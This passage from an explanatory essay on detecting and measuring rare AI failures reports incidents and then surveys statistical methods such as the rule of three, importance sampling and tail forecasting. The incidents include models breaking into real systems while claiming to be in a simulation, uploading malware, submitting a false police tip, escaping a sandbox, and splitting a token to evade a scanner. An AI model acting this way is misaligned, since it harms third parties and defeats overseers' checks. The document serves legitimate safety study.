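The effect may be getting stronger. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures from the model's safety report and objects that the report gives little or no indication of whether the effect makes the model look safer or less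 safe than it is, or by how much.

### Taking the real world for a simulation

Mistaking a real situation for a constructed one can be more dangerous than the reverse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources found no additional cases of that severity.

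In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install packages from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One machine leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

The model kept writing that all of this was a simulation. Researchers later showed the outputs it had received to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but in the original run the model had clearly made that judgment at only about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but not what it did. Telling the model explicitly that the server was live on the public internet stopped the upload, but in 22% of those reruns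 it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes (one in 4,000), the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or program was only simulated. Training on constructed scenarios may have contributed to this, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. The behaviour became less common during training, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it, and Anthropic didn't find a definite cause. But if simulated episodes never include a case where the excuse is false, the model gets no direct practice at recognising one.

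Other constructed scenarios helped. Anthropic had built exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Later, researchers returned to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued with a larger set of such exercises. They then scored how far each version bent the evidence to suit its task, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10:

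| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Continued with more of these exercises | 2.8 |

Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. The test scenarios were not part of the training, which suggests that the lesson generalised, but they were also simulations.

In a simulated copy of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so their results also can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one.

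Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was. None of them had included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code, and used link shorteners to get past a browsing tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal impact.

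Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. It filled in the police tip form and claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

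Haiku 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on constructed honeypots like the blackmail test. Its failure with the police form illustrates how different a real failure can look from those tests, though a single case can't show how well the training worked. The form involved neither a goal to protect nor an obvious temptation, both of which were present in the honeypots. The model only had to notice that real detectives might read what it wrote.

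The incident also fits what Li and colleagues found about rules. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A model that had learned the reasons for those rules might have treated submitting a false tip in a murder case as prohibited too.

### Building scenarios from real failures

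Developers can make constructed scenarios more realistic by starting from failures that have already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it did things that the existing tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another, a scanner blocked a request containing a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

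OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also found that the model forgot instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. According to OpenAI, improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is one of the few reports of gains carrying over from constructed scenarios to actual work.

The evidence is still limited. When OpenAI restored access, it also added a monitor that could pause the model, so the absence of serious incidents over the following weeks can't be credited to training alone. Developers can use this approach, like replay, only after a first failure, and that failure may do more harm than these did.

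## How can one tell whether a rare failure has been removed?

A test that finds no failures is weak evidence that a rare failure is gone, because the same test would often have found none before the fix. Even showing that a fix has halved the failure rate takes a lot of data. Every version of the injury filter described in an earlier section missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving, the researchers would have needed about 55,000 injuries per version. Researchers have found ways to measure rare failures with less testing, in some cases by a factor of a thousand or more, but nearly all of these methods can miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

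### Three million clean trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A clean test rules out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have made such a test less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

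$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion. If a developer stops at three million and the model then answers a billion queries, up to about 1,000 failures would still be compatible with the test.

Staging the dangerous situation makes the test much shorter. In the emergency example, 300 staged emergencies without a failure show that the car fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies. Since one episode in 10,000 is an emergency, fewer than one in a million episodes would then involve such a failure. Ordinary driving would take three million episodes to show this. Staging works only if the engineers know how often emergencies occur and the staged ones resemble the real ones.

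Repeated testing makes a clean test, one that finds no failures, weaker evidence that the failure has been removed. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the developers run three million trials, find a failure, make a change that has no effect, and test again. Each test has a 5% chance of being clean. After 14 rounds, the chance that at least one test was clean is just over one half.

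The trials also have to be independent. A developer who draws 3,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has three million responses but only 1,000 prompts. If the failure depends on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000, the test has a 90% chance of including no such prompts.

### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. In an earlier example, prompts about a live customer database made up one in 1,000 training prompts but one in five at a company that uses the model to manage its databases. Suppose the developers test on the training mix and see no failures in three million trials, which gives an upper bound of one failure in a million prompts. About 3,000 of those trials concern a database, so the model could still fail on one database prompt in 1,000. At the company, that would be one failure in 5,000 prompts,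 or 200 times the bound from the test.

If the test leaves out the dangerous situation, no number of clean trials can bound the failure rate. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could write 2032 into their prompts, but only if they thought to test that year.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest testing on a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive in use. The one input that triggers the failure might then have a probability far below one in a billion. Random sampling would almost never draw it, so the approach needs better ways to estimate tiny probabilities. It also needs a strict definition of catastrophe, because under a loose definition a model's accidental output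 on a strange input could count as catastrophic.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

If testers knew which situations were likely to cause a failure, they could skip the rest, but a good agent fails too rarely to reveal those situations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid robot that has to stay standing. By the end of about 300,000 training episodes, it fell only once in 110,000. At that rate, another 300,000 episodes would produce about three falls, too few to learn what causes them.

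Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, though, and the training log already contained their failures. Uesato and colleagues used that log to train a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration. The starting situation is a pose for the humanoid and the shape of the track in their second task, a driving game. The predictor only has to rank situations by how dangerous they are, so its estimates of the final agent's failure rate can be wrong.

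To find a failure, the algorithm draws many starting situations (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid), runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

Estimating the failure rate takes more care, because testing only the riskiest situations would exaggerate it. Let p(x) be the natural probability of situation x and f(x) its predicted risk. The algorithm draws situations in proportion to

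$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

and corrects with importance weights. A situation with 100 times the predicted risk comes up ten times as often as it naturally would, relative to the other, and each failure in it counts one tenth as much. The square root appears because the same situation sometimes ends in failure and sometimes doesn't. It gives the most precise estimate when the predictor is accurate. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as no situation that can cause failure has a predicted risk of zero.

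The table gives the number of episodes each method needed. The first two rows are medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the rate within a factor of three, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

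The predictor reduced the number of tests needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The reduction in time was smaller because the predictor also has to be trained. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while training the predictor took 70 minutes and finding a fall with it took another six. The reduction was also smaller for estimating the failure rate, a factor of 14 for driving and 34 for the humanoid, because the tests then have to cover all the ways of failing and not just one.

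Uesato and colleagues also tried retesting the agent in the situations where it had failed during training. On the humanoid, this usually worked better than random testing, but one of the five agents passed every retest and still fell in other poses. A developer who checks a fix only against the recorded failures could likewise wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the tests could not rank those 36. If the episodes were split evenly, each version had 10,000, and by the rule of three a clean record of that length excludes only failure rates above one in 3,300. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not the best, because reliability rose and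 fell during training.

On the driving task, the researchers also trained the agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold. Most of the adversarial training experiments did not include such a direct measurement of failure rate.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same way as its weaker, earlier versions. This is plausible for a robot that loses its balance, but less so for a language model that gains a new ability late in training, such as breaking into a server, because earlier versions could not have failed in that way.

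### Failures that build up step by step

Uesato and colleagues choose only how an episode starts. Some failures need a particular series of events, such as several gusts of wind from the same side. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train a second policy to choose those events. At each step, this policy takes the current state as input and picks a disturbance. The algorithm corrects for the policy's choices by multiplying the importance weights of all the steps.

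This second policy would learn nothing if only real failures counted. The algorithm therefore trains it on near misses first. It starts with a looser definition of failure and tightens it as the policy improves, so that a fixed share of episodes always counts as failures.

Corso and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that a simple controller keeps upright for 20 steps against random pushes. In the version where a push can have any strength, the pendulum falls about twice in 100,000 episodes, to the left or the right. Each method had 50,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

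| Method | Average error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 103% |
| One learned policy | 51% |
| Two learned policies | 10% |
| Four learned policies | 14% |

The single policy tended to learn to push the pendulum over on one side only, so its estimate included about half of the failures. The estimate was always too low, and its error barely varied between the ten runs (standard deviation of two percentage points), so engineers who repeated the test to check it would have got similar wrong answers each time.

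Two policies, each trained only on the episodes it explained better than the other, specialised in different sides. This works for a pendulum because it can fall in only two ways, and the researchers knew that. They report that early trials failed when the disturbances had many dimensions, as they would in city traffic.

### Estimating outputs that never appear

Testers of language models can use information that a simple count of failures leaves out. Wu and Hilton compared methods of estimating rare probabilities on three small models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of a certain type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities with about four billion samples and picked tokens whose probabilities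 were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 samples.

One approach searches for inputs that trigger the target token. It starts from a random input and repeatedly replaces one token, preferring replacements that make the target more likely, then corrects for this preference with importance weights. The other approach uses the model's activations, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a token, and doesn't need to find an input that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations for 65,000 inputs, split each list into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gives about four billion artificial cases, some of which produce the target token.

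On the four-layer model, guessing the same probability for every token was typically off by a factor of about 14. Recombining activations reduced this to about 9, and the best search method to about 5. The methods' errors would be somewhat larger in practice, because the researchers first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be available.

Recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true, and taking more samples did not remove the resulting error. Wu and Hilton still consider this kind of method promising, because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is hard to find. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of each code is easy to estimate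 by treating the output as random. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. This amounts to adversarial training if the estimate comes from a search method. Training on an estimate from recombination could also reduce the chance of failures that nobody has found an example of.

A search that finds no failures returns an estimate of zero, the same result it would give if the failure had been removed. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happens with the rarest tokens. Their own method also works on activations. It breaks the rare event into stages, much as a probability of one in a million can be reached through six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, copies them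 and varies the copies slightly.

Whether this method beats recombination depends on which errors matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. Overestimating is probably safer when deciding whether a catastrophic failure is gone.

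All of these tests concern a single token from a tiny model. As Wu and Hilton point out, developers could block a single dangerous token, while the failures that worry people involve long responses or a series of actions.

### Forecasting the worst query among many

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be if a few hundred test queries all seem safe. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without seeing the model write it. The calculation may show that two queries the model refused differ a thousandfold in elicitation probability.

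They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of queries n. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, then approximately

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where the algorithm estimates the constants C and k from the ten riskiest test queries. The form comes from extreme value theory, which an earlier section used to extrapolate financial losses.

For example, suppose the one-in-100 level is about one in 9 million and the one-in-1,000 level is about one in 160,000. The values of −ln Q are then 16 and 12, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by three quarters. Extending this pattern gives 9 at n = 10,000 and 6.75 at n = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the harmful response about once in 850 attempts, although a test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful responses.

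Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

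A developer could make such a forecast before and after safety training to see whether the tail has shrunk or the failures have only become too rare for the test to show. But the forecast assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. It can account for someone eventually finding a better version of a known trick, but not for the invention of a new one.

### An altered copy of the model

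An agent that usually handles a prompt well may occasionally take a disastrous action on the same prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates how often this happens by training a copy of the model to produce the failure, sampling from the copy, and using importance weights to correct for the difference between the copy and the original.

The training has two conflicting aims. It should make the failure common in the copy, but it should also raise the probability of all the ways the failure can happen by about the same factor, to avoid the huge weights that a poor proposal produces. The algorithm therefore penalises the copy for moving away from the original model, and strengthens the penalty whenever the weights become too uneven.

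In most of the tests, the researchers estimated how often a given word appears in a response of 10 to 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probability very accurately. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2.6 billion. For 60 words with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, 128 responses from the trained copy of GPT-2 were enough to put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Training each copy took another 38,400 responses. Even with this training included, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of random sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million.

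Events with several parts were harder. For three words in any order, which had a probability of about four in a million, the saving was only a factor of 11. For three words in a fixed order, which had a probability of one in 10,000, random sampling was more efficient, because the event is common enough that training a copy takes more effort than it saves.

The main danger, as with the pendulum, is that the copy misses a route to failure. Suppose an agent can destroy a customer database with an erase command or through a faulty backup script. After safety training, it uses the command once in a billion runs, but the script still destroys the database once in 100,000. If the copy learns only to use the command, the estimate will be about one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of 10,000. Nothing in the sample will reveal the error. The paper acknowledges that the observed weights cannot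 certify that the copy has found every route.

As a precaution, developers can reward the copy for something that every version of the failure requires. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they can reward any attempt to delete data. Many of the resulting runs will not be real failures, but the final count ignores those runs, so they only waste samples, which does much less harm than missing a route to the failure. In the database example, the developers could reward any action that changes the stored records, which would cover both the command and the script. They would still have to know that all these failures involve changing the records.

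### What millions of driverless miles show

Driverless cars have more data from real use than most systems with rare and dangerous failures. Even so, Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare, and can happen in so many different ways, that most driving data contain almost no information about them.

One way to check for rare failures is to make test traffic more dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, train simulated drivers to cut in or brake when this is most likely to cause a crash, then use importance weights to estimate the natural crash rate. Most moments in traffic are harmless whatever the other drivers do, so the algorithm removes them from the training data and connects the critical ones. The method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000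 times faster. The researchers also used it to test a real car on tracks with simulated traffic. However, it covers only dangers created by other drivers.

The best evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The company compared its crash record over many millions of driverless miles with that of human drivers and found that its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes. The cars have driven too many miles for luck to explain the difference.

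Cars with a good average record can still handle a rare situation badly, such as a road closed for construction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and driverless cars had 180:

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| In unusual road closures | 1 | 10 |
| Everywhere else | 999 | 170 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 |

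The driverless cars do ten times worse than people in road closures, yet their injury total is still 82% lower. If they had handled closures as well as people do, it would have been 83% lower, a difference too small to notice. If a car drove into a closure and nobody was hurt, the mistake would not appear in the injury statistics.

Miles driven by a fleet of self-driving cars are not independent trials. The cars share software, so if one mishandles a road closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. For the same reason, a thousand cars that pass one well-marked closure safely provide little more evidence than a single car does.

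Even if the cars drove 300 million miles without a certain kind of crash, that crash could still happen. The rule of three would show only that it happens less than about once in 100 million miles. To check whether a software update has fixed a problem with closures, it makes more sense to count closures than miles. About 300 closures without a mistake would show that the cars now fail at fewer than 1% of them, provided that these closures are as varied as those the cars will meet later.
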